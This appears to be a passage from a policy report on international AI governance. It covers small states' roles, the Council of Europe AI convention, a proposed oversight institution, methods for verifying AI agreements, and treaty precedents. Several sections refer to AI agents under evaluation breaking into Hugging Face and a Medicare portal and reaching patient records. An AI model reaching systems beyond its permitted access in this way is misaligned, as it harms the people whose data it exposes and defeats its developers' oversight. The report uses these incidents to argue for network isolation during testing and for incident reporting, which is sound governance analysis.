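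These hosts were lucky with their timing. Norway and Finland had a text ready when leaders were looking for something to sign. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that close to 50 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in 2025, and 135 did in 2026 (transcript in Goldberg, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). Most of the rise since 2017 therefore came in the year of the break-ins.

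Chairing an existing body can have more lasting effects. In 2019 Slovakia presided over the adoption of the OECD's AI Principles, which influenced the G20's principles the same year. Slovakia also led the working group that updated the OECD principles in 2024. The *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, adds that the OECD's definitions inform both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. A chair rarely writes such a text alone, and the OECD would have found another chair if Slovakia had declined. Still, someone has to find wording that everyone can accept, and a small state can do this because it takes more patience than power.

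### Expertise that others can use

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including American and Chinese researchers, to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the research into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling them after release. The participants also looked for research that competing companies and countries would all benefit from sharing.

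The document does not commit anyone to fund or carry out any of this. It is valuable because specialists from the United States and China accepted a common list, about a year before Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. Singapore was a convenient host because it has working relations with both countries and technical staff who could run the meeting.

The *AI Playbook* is for officials with limited resources. Singapore and Rwanda compiled it for the Forum of Small States, an informal UN group that Singapore helped found in 1992. Members said their main constraints were too little money, small home markets, poor access to data and a shortage of specialists. The playbook gives examples they can copy, such as Estonia's programme to train 10% of its public employees each year. It also points to Moonshot, free software that Singapore later used in the safety institutes' joint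 tests. Those tests gave other governments a practical reason to learn a small country's tool.

A small state can teach other countries' officials, though this takes longer than publishing. By September 2024, officials from more than 25 countries had attended Singapore's one-week courses for the Forum. Officials can learn whom to call in a week, but they need longer to learn how to evaluate an AI agent.

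### 108 votes

The Forum has 108 members, or 56% of the UN's members. (Membership is loose, and the playbook's contributors include Cambodia and Zambia, which have well over ten million people.) If all 108 voted together, they could pass an ordinary General Assembly resolution on their own. Budget questions need two-thirds of the votes cast, or 129 if every UN member votes, so the Forum would need 21 more.

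Members of the Forum of Small States rarely vote as a group, and the Forum exists to exchange views rather than give instructions. A better example of a small state's influence on AI is the resolution that created the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. Costa Rica, which has about five million people, co-led the negotiations with Spain, and the United States later failed to stop the General Assembly from appointing the Panel's members.

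Votes can therefore create a body, choose its members and set its agenda. They cannot oblige OpenAI to show that body an unreleased model.

### Norway's shares and electricity

A few small states are rich enough to own part of the companies they want to influence. Norway's sovereign wealth fund manages $2.1 trillion, according to Geo News' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). It holds about 1% of the largest technology companies, according to Digi.no's *Å ikke velge er også et valg*, a Norwegian commentary.

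In June 2026 the fund supported a shareholder proposal that Google's parent company, Alphabet, opposed. The proposal asked for a report on the risks of governments using Google's cloud and AI services, for example for surveillance. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that the coalition behind it held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares. That was about 0.05 per cent of the company, so the fund's support mattered far more than the coalition's own votes. Even so, the coalition expected to lose, because Alphabet's founders hold special shares with about half of all the votes.

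The fund usually votes with company boards. Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, examined the fund's votes at about 850 technology companies since 2013 and found that it had supported 89.8% of proposals from boards and opposed 54.6% of those from shareholders, according to MojaNorwegia's *Norweski gigant pod ostrzałem. Najsłynniejszy fundusz świata blokował rozwój?* (2026). The proposals it opposed included several that asked companies to find out more about the ethics and risks of AI. Carine Smith Ihenacho, who is responsible for the fund's voting, replied that boards know their companies best and that shareholders' proposals can be too detailed. The fund prefers to persuade companies in private, which may work, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

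Norway's government also can't simply order the fund to campaign for AI safety, because the fund has a financial mandate and operates at arm's length from politicians. In October 2026 an expert committee recommended giving Norges Bank, the central bank that runs the fund, more responsibility for following up with companies (NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026)). If parliament agrees, the bank could ask AI companies to disclose serious incidents and hire independent auditors, since both affect the value of the shares the fund holds. If Anthropic's stock market listing goes ahead, the bank may soon be able to ask Anthropic as a shareholder.

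Cheap electricity is the other asset. In July 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a data centre near Narvik, in northern Norway, that would run on hydropower. Norwegian start-ups and researchers were to have priority access to some of the computing power, but the announcement gave the government no right to test OpenAI's models. A small state can ask for that right before it grants planning permission, but it has much less to offer in return afterwards.

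### A switch that somebody dares to use

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants every sale of an AI system to the country to include a right to switch it off. No supplier appears to have publicly agreed to this. Large companies might not object much, since customers can already cancel most subscriptions.

The harder part is keeping a service running after its model is switched off. Suppose a ministry uses a model to process benefit claims and learns that it has been leaking personal data. If no staff can still process claims by hand, the minister will hesitate to switch the model off. A useful contract would also let the ministry export its records in a format another system can read, and require the supplier to report faults quickly. The ministry itself would have to keep a manual procedure and rehearse it. None of this needs a treaty or a large market, although a supplier is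 more likely to accept terms that several governments request together.

### Languages that large institutes miss

Small states also have knowledge that laboratories in London or San Francisco lack. Berliner Zeitung quotes Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's Scientific Panel, as saying that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Safety instructions can also fail in such languages, as the institutes found when they jointly tested models in ten languages.

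Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, showed in 2023 that a developer may welcome a small state's knowledge of its own language. Its government worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, and about 40 volunteers corrected the model's answers. An earlier attempt to train a model on 300,000 Icelandic examples had produced disappointing results. The project was meant to preserve the language, but the same volunteers could have checked whether the model gave dangerous advice in Icelandic that it refused to give in English.

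Singapore went further and built its own model, SEA-LION, trained on South-East Asian languages. By June 2026 people had downloaded it more than 200,000 times, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). Few small states could afford to build a model, but most could pay a dozen nurses, teachers and police officers to try one out before their ministry buys it. As Gill pointed out to Goldberg, AI also causes harm far from the frontier, wherever people deploy it without understanding the local context.

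### Pooling in three regions

Some tasks are too large for one small administration, such as running a contact point that would receive urgent warnings about AI incidents. Staffing one desk day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. An official who works 200 eight-hour days supplies 1,600 hours, so the desk needs about five and a half officials. If eight countries share it, each has to provide about two-thirds of one official's time.

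The Nordic and Baltic countries are the best placed to do this. The eight countries have about 34 million people in total, and all belong to NATO, so they already exchange classified information. Norway will chair their digital cooperation in 2027 and has made the safety of the most advanced models its first priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The countries' ministers agreed in Copenhagen on 6 November that the region relies too much on a few digital suppliers, and pointed to closer cooperation on buying cloud connections. They have not announced a shared incident desk or a joint testing team. Norway would need to propose either one early in its term, because a chair serves for only a year.

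The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which Singapore will chair in 2027, is more divided. Five of its 11 members co-founded China's World AI Cooperation Organization, two belong to the American-led Pax Silica, and four had joined neither by September 2026. Singapore's plans are correspondingly modest. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants to help small firms adopt AI and to invest in shared language models, governance toolkits and training. A Chinese scholar writing in Global Times suggested that regional groups could also build systems for reporting safety incidents and cooperate against AI-enabled fraud. Fraud may be the easiest subject for ASEAN, since it affects people in every member state and governments can oppose it without choosing between Washington and Beijing.

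Caribbean states aim first to agree on a common position. The regional bloc, CARICOM, has 15 member states with fewer than 20 million people in total. In July, a regional task force recommended common AI policies. In September, Jamaica's technology minister, Andrew Wheatley, told parliamentarians that one coordinated position carries much more weight than 15 separate ones (Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026)). He also complained that many speech systems do not understand Caribbean English and creoles.

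Shared computing is more practical. One island might need a cluster of AI chips to test models for only a few weeks a year, so ten islands could take turns using the same one. Participants in Bridgetown discussed such regional pools, but Berliner Zeitung describes them as only a proposal. The islands would have to agree on who pays, who goes first after an incident, and whether one country's health records may leave its territory. They would also want a second site in case a hurricane disabled the first when everyone needed it.

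### Six response teams

An incident response team receives reports of attacks, finds the affected systems, isolates them and restores them. According to World Bank figures that Gill cited, low-income countries have six such teams and high-income countries have 500. There are about 25 low-income countries, so at least three-quarters of them have no team.

The figures do not measure the quality of any team, and they reflect poverty more than size. Norway and Singapore are small but well defended, while some low-income countries have tens of millions of people. The states that struggle most are both small and poor, such as Lesotho or Sierra Leone. Even if they signed calls for incident reporting, they might have nobody to read the reports.

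Even a rich small state has few specialists, and the same person may cover AI, data protection and telecoms. It also depends on foreign suppliers. About half of the 700 employees at Norway's wealth fund write their own tools with Anthropic's Claude, according to Geo News. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force one of Anthropic's models offline, so Norwegian officials already know how quickly an American decision can remove a system that people rely on.

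### Singapore between two blocs

Suppliers' governments can also press small states to choose a side. Singapore, with about six million people, was a founding signatory of Pax Silica in December 2025. In 2026 China invited it to join the rival organisation in Shanghai. On 9 September Teo told parliament that the government was considering the invitation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026).

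The United States and China had both been lobbying other governments. CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) reported in August that a draft American letter described signing the Pax Silica declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The United States was preparing to warn a dozen countries that it would exclude them if they joined China's group. Chinese officials had reportedly offered ASEAN governments "exclusive privileges" for backing that group.

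Singapore could gain from joining the organisation. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore thinks membership would give it more say over AI standards if the organisation does real work and acts independently, according to the Taiwanese site yam News. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy thinks membership could give Singapore access to technology it cannot develop alone and make it less dependent on the United States. Analysts also warned that Washington might restrict technology exports in response. That would seriously hurt an economy that depends on advanced manufacturing and foreign investment. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic is setting up an office in Singapore.

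Teo has avoided treating the decision as a choice between patrons. In June she argued for choosing AI by what it can do, not where it comes from (AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026)). In September she told parliament that Singapore has separate digital dialogues with Washington and Beijing, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. She also said it was hard to tell which standards bodies would become influential, and Singapore cared most about whether their standards would work together.

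Singapore has put its diplomatic effort into forums that belong to neither bloc. It signed the Call for Control in September. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, but not too late for new rules and institutions. In *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, Garekar (2026) quotes him as wanting to "explore" such a convention, which is weaker than the headline's "proposes". In October he called for a compact between governments and technology firms, on the condition that small states have a say in shaping it (CNA, *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact*, 2026).

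Waiting seems the right choice for now. Singapore can see whether the Shanghai organisation produces useful standards before joining and risking its access to American technology, and the invitation will probably remain open because China wants members whom other countries respect. However, the founding members may write the first standards without Singapore.

### An example: 2,000 working days

Suppose a prosperous state of five million people, a member of a regional group like the Nordic-Baltic one, has ten officials who work on AI. Each works 200 days a year, so the government has 2,000 working days to divide between tasks in 2027.

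Suppose also that officials need 60 days per forum to read drafts, brief ministers and travel before they can contribute anything. A state that follows 12 forums spends 720 days keeping up and has about 107 days left to contribute to each. If it follows only five, it spends 300 days keeping up and has 340 left for each, enough for one or two officials to become experts.

| Forum or task | Choice | Days | Why |
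|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control: expert work on serious incidents | Lead | 600 | No large power controls it, and a good definition can travel to other forums |
| Regional group: shared incident desk and testers | Join | 450 | Cheaper than doing it alone |
| Safety tests in the national language | Join the institutes' work | 300 | Few others can do them |
| UN Global Dialogue in New York, and the UN's risk framework | Join | 250 | Every state has a voice, and the UN needs common terms |
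| Geneva summit | Join | 150 | Switzerland is the host, so offer it a finished text |
| G20 compact | Skip | 20 | Not a member; send comments to a friendly one |
| Pax Silica and China's organisation | Skip | 30 | Read what they publish; membership is mainly a trade decision |
| Reserve | Keep | 200 | An incident will not wait for the calendar |

The state leads on incidents because it can use the same work several times. Its officials could draft a definition of a serious incident and a one-page reporting form by May. They could then offer both to the Swiss for the June summit, and submit them to the UN and to a G20 member willing to take them to Manchester in November. If the drafts are bad, the state will have wasted 600 days, which is a reason to test the form first on real cases such as the Medicare breach.

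Sharing the incident desk saves the most days. Running it alone would take about 1,100 of the 2,000 days, while a one-eighth share takes fewer than 140. The other 310 days in that row are for work with the region's testers.

Priorities should differ from state to state. A state with no incident response team should build one first, even if it then can't lead anything abroad. Norway should devote more time to its region in 2027, when it holds the chair. An EU member would need to set aside days for Brussels, where officials enforce binding rules on developers. But nearly every small government would do better to send two well-prepared people to a few meetings than one overstretched person to all of them.

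### Do small states add only signatures?

None of the small states behind the Call for Control could have stopped the agents that entered Hugging Face. Their signatures may help a norm spread but cannot replace those of the United States and China.

A small state's contribution is more fairly judged by what would be missing without it. The OECD would have found someone else to chair the work on its AI principles, and Emmanuel Macron would probably have held his Paris meeting without Norway and Finland. The Singapore Consensus is harder to replace, because few other places could have brought American and Chinese specialists together so easily. If small states don't test models in Icelandic or Jamaican Creole, or report what an AI agent did inside a Barbadian bank, probably no one else will.

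So the sceptic is right about only some states. A government that signs the Call without assigning anyone to its expert groups contributes nothing beyond its signature.

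## What would a binding agreement need?

Governments have written one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. More than two years later, the treaty has not taken effect, and it would do little about frontier AI even if it were in force.

### The Council of Europe's convention

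Members promise that public authorities, and companies working for them, will use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks to those values and let people challenge decisions in which an AI system significantly affected their rights, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations.

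The treaty's requirements are much weaker for companies that aren't acting on behalf of public authorities. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each member must "address" the risks these companies create, but it can do so either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

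The treaty also has three exemptions. A member need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, and it does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights.

Hoxtell explains how the gaps arose. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for government use of AI, and Canada, Japan and Britain supported them. Companies seem to have been content with this, since far fewer of their representatives attended the plenary meetings once a working draft came out in July 2023. The United States did want to include national security, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The European Commission could not agree, because EU members had insisted on keeping national security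 out of the AI Act.

The treaty would have done little to help in the Medicare breach. OpenAI's agent was being tested, but the research exemption might not have applied because the agent could have reached patient records. Even then, the United States could have chosen "other appropriate measures" for OpenAI. The United States has not ratified the treaty, and Australia has not signed it.

Twenty states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights by October 2026, according to its entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty takes effect a little over three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members, according to LexBlog. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications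 must come from countries that are, such as Norway or Britain.

Signing the treaty already creates a small legal duty not to defeat its purpose. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) summarises an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning that governments get credit for supporting a binding treaty before it binds them. Domestic approval takes time, and some governments may also hesitate to ratify because this would create a conference of members that interprets the treaty and monitors how they carry it out.

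The negotiators had accepted softer terms to attract more countries. The United States signed but has not ratified, and the treaty has far fewer supporters than the New Delhi declaration. It contains no capability thresholds or tests for dangerous abilities, and it does not require members to warn each other about incidents within a set time. Its preamble allows governments to add instruments on specific issues, so they could attach a protocol on frontier AI, but they would still have to settle the arguments about companies and security that they avoided the first time.

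### What a new institution would do

The Call for Control, published by Finland's president, does not explain how its proposed institution would set standards, enable verification or convene states. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also asked for an international oversight body, according to the Russian-language article *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026).

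The scientists' open letter says developers should cut potentially dangerous models off from outside networks during tests, and this rule is a good candidate for the first *standard*. It would probably have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and an inspector can check a network connection far more easily than a model's intentions. Developers would have to build offline copies of websites for tests that need them, such as OpenAI's question about medical spending. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign the letter, called the incidents engineering failures and not evidence of an existential threat. The rule makes sense on his view too, since isolation is an engineering remedy.

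Other standards, such as a test of hacking ability, will go out of date as models improve. If members had to ratify every revision, the treaty would always lag behind the models. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer solved this problem by letting a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. The tighter limits bind every member. An AI treaty could similarly put the duty to test in its main text and the tests in an annex that members update by vote. The network of safety institutes could draft the annex.

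Washington would object that countries without frontier developers could then impose tests on American ones. The original ozone rules dealt with a similar worry by requiring the majority to account for at least half of members' consumption of the chemicals. If an AI treaty applied the same rule to computing power, the United States would have a veto, because it has well over half the capacity of the leading AI supercomputers.

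*Convening states* needs a measurement, a trigger and a set of duties. Suppose the annex sets a threshold at a model that breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital's network, without human help, in three of ten attempts. The process could then run like this:

1. The developer runs the test during training and before release, because nobody else has the model yet.
2. The safety institute of the developer's home country repeats it, and so does an institute from another member. The highest of the three scores counts.
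3. If that score reaches three in ten, the home government alerts the institution within 72 hours and members' experts meet within a week.
4. The developer holds the model back in the meantime.

The home country would have to observe that delay, protect the model's weights from theft, and tell the other countries enough about the weaknesses the model exploits for them to fix those weaknesses in their own hospitals. In return, the others would have to keep what they learn secret. They would also have to apply the same rule to their own developers, or the home country would lose its lead by being cautious.

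Someone has to decide when the delay ends. The home country could block the delay if imposing it required every member's consent, and a rival could prolong it for commercial reasons if every member had to agree to end it. A fixed period of perhaps 60 days would avoid both problems. After that, the home government would decide alone and publish its reasons.

No government has such duties today. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" danger level, no agreement required anyone to meet in response.

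### How one country could check another

During those 60 days, other countries would want evidence that the developer was holding the model back and that nobody else was secretly training a similar one. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a checker has to confirm that the developer trained its declared model as claimed and that the test results are real. To detect undeclared work, the checker also has to account for everything that known data centres did and make sure there are no hidden ones.

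*Reports* from developers and governments are the easiest verification method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a central body for anonymous incident reports as highly feasible within a year. But a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, as was the case in the first weeks after the Medicare breach.

*Inspections* can test whether a report is true. Inspectors might interview staff in a neutral place, with guarantees of privacy and safety, and look for contradictions in their accounts. This too could start within a year if countries agreed. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also relies on *challenge inspections*, in which a member that suspects a violation can have inspectors sent to the site. These work better for buildings and chips than for software,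 because staff can copy a model elsewhere before the inspectors arrive.

*Monitoring large computing sites* means comparing what a data centre did with what its owner declared. Suppose a site has 10,000 AI chips, which can do 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. The owner declares 5 million for training and 1 million for serving customers, but power readings suggest that every chip was busy all month. The owner then has to explain the other 1.2 million chip-hours. To check the declared training, inspectors could rerun samples of it on a small cluster that both sides guard.

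Baker and colleagues describe three ways to collect such evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Some chips already have basic security features, but as of July 2025 the full systems still needed much more research, and until that is done a determined state could probably get round them. The systems are also meant to monitor projects that use thousands of chips for months. The Medicare breach happened during an evaluation that OpenAI could have declared truthfully, so counting chip-hours would not have revealed it.

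*Whistle-blowers* can expose almost any kind of violation, and exposure becomes more likely as more people know about it. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, one with ten people would have about a 10% chance of exposure and one with 100 people about 63%. A government would pick loyal staff, so the real chances could be much lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests guaranteeing asylum to people who come forward. The draft treaty also discusses paying them, but notes that other countries may see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

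| Method | Can detect | Misses | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Incidents and test results the developer knows about | Whatever it overlooks or hides | Yes |
| Inspections and interviews | Missing safeguards, undeclared equipment, contradictory accounts | Software that staff have moved, well-rehearsed lies | Yes, where the state consents |
| Monitoring of computing sites | Large undeclared training runs at known sites | Hidden sites, small projects, accidents during declared work | Not against a determined cheat |
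| Whistle-blowers | Any violation that staff know about | Small projects with loyal staff | Yes, but nobody knows how well it would work |

An agreement signed soon would have to rely on verification methods that depend on people being willing to talk, because methods that depend less on this are not ready. The parties could therefore verify incident reporting and network isolation reasonably well, but not a worldwide limit on training.

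All of this requires consent from the countries where the developers are based. Chatham House argued in March 2026 that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Baker and colleagues' designs are meant to avoid this problem by analysing the data confidentially, so that inspectors never see a model's weights. Even then, China and the United States would each have to trust a device that people from the other country had helped to build.

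Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would also run their own checks, including through their intelligence agencies. Most small states cannot do this, so they would need a shared inspectorate more than either great power would.

### Nuclear inspectors, ozone and landmines

The International Atomic Energy Agency, Jonas Gahr Støre's model for an AI institution, had few of its present powers when it opened in 1957. At first it inspected particular reactors and materials under separate agreements. It began broad inspections only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and in 1972 Finland became the first country to bring a full inspection agreement into force. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, and in 1997 governments agreed to give the agency stronger powers.

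So a weak institution can grow, but an AI agency that opened in 2027 and kept to the same timetable would not begin broad inspections until 2042. The comparison also understates the difficulty for AI, because nuclear inspectors mainly check countries that have promised not to build weapons. The recognised nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programmes to inspection, but an AI agency would most need to check the leading AI powers.

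Governments could follow the Montreal Protocol by helping poorer countries pay the costs of joining as well as restricting trade with countries that stay out. The protocol banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members. In 1990 members added a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member now belongs. A similar fund for AI, such as the one António Guterres has proposed, could pay for testers and incident response teams. But the ozone negotiators had an advantage because chemical companies could soon sell substitutes, while a hospital that loses access to a frontier model may have nothing comparable to buy.

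The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, and more than 160 states joined it without the United States, Russia or China. Its members destroyed tens of millions of mines. But between December 2025 and February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left. Each borders Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

A treaty without the great powers is at risk when a member fears an outsider that keeps the forbidden weapon. Finland, Estonia and Latvia signed the Call for Control within a year of leaving the mine ban, so they presumably don't reject international rules in general. They would probably stay in an AI treaty that required testing and incident reports, but would be much more likely to leave one that stopped them from using the strongest models to defend themselves while Russia used whatever it could get.

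### Who should go first?

Supporters of AI rules disagree about which countries should join first. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want to start with willing middle powers. As PYMNTS summarises their plan, these countries would bring a joint safety agenda and clear red lines to the Geneva summit in June 2027, and broader cooperation would then encourage the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards. According to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a practical reason to begin with few countries is that the big summits are too crowded, with too many agendas, to reach a meaningful agreement.

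This plan's weakness is that willing states have been slow to bind themselves. Norway, Canada, Iceland and Moldova signed both the Council of Europe's convention and the Call for Control. None had ratified the convention by October 2026, although it demands little and their four ratifications would bring it into force. Perhaps they see no hurry because it does so little. But a treaty with inspections would be harder to get through their parliaments and would still leave out most of the developers.

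Others would wait for a bargain between the United States and China. The main argument for waiting, made by Baker and colleagues, is that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same. They also point out that rivals have cooperated on extreme dangers before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis. But other governments cannot make the bargain happen. The incident channel of September 2026 falls far short of a treaty with inspections, and according to Chatham House, the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. Countries could wait for years and then have no text of their own to propose.

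According to Chatham House's March 2026 paper, rapid progress is likely only after a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing become unacceptable and opponents can no longer block a deal. But people would have to be harmed first, and some AI disasters might leave no chance to act afterwards. A crisis may also fail to bring governments together. The paper calls the response to COVID-19 disjointed and warns that people could blame the wrong culprit. If an AI agent shut down a power grid and nobody could establish whose agent it was, Washington and Beijing might well accuse each other. The opportunity for a deal also passes quickly, and unprepared governments may rush into building a bad system.

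Chatham House therefore wants governments to prepare now by drafting treaty texts, agreeing on red lines, and giving safety institutes a formal role in a crisis. Willing states could do most of this without the great powers, so the first and third approaches are more compatible than they seem.

The response to Chernobyl is the most encouraging example. Exactly five months after the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them across a border. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it the day it was adopted. Governments could act so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before. The expert groups working on the Call for Control could write equivalent guidelines for AI.
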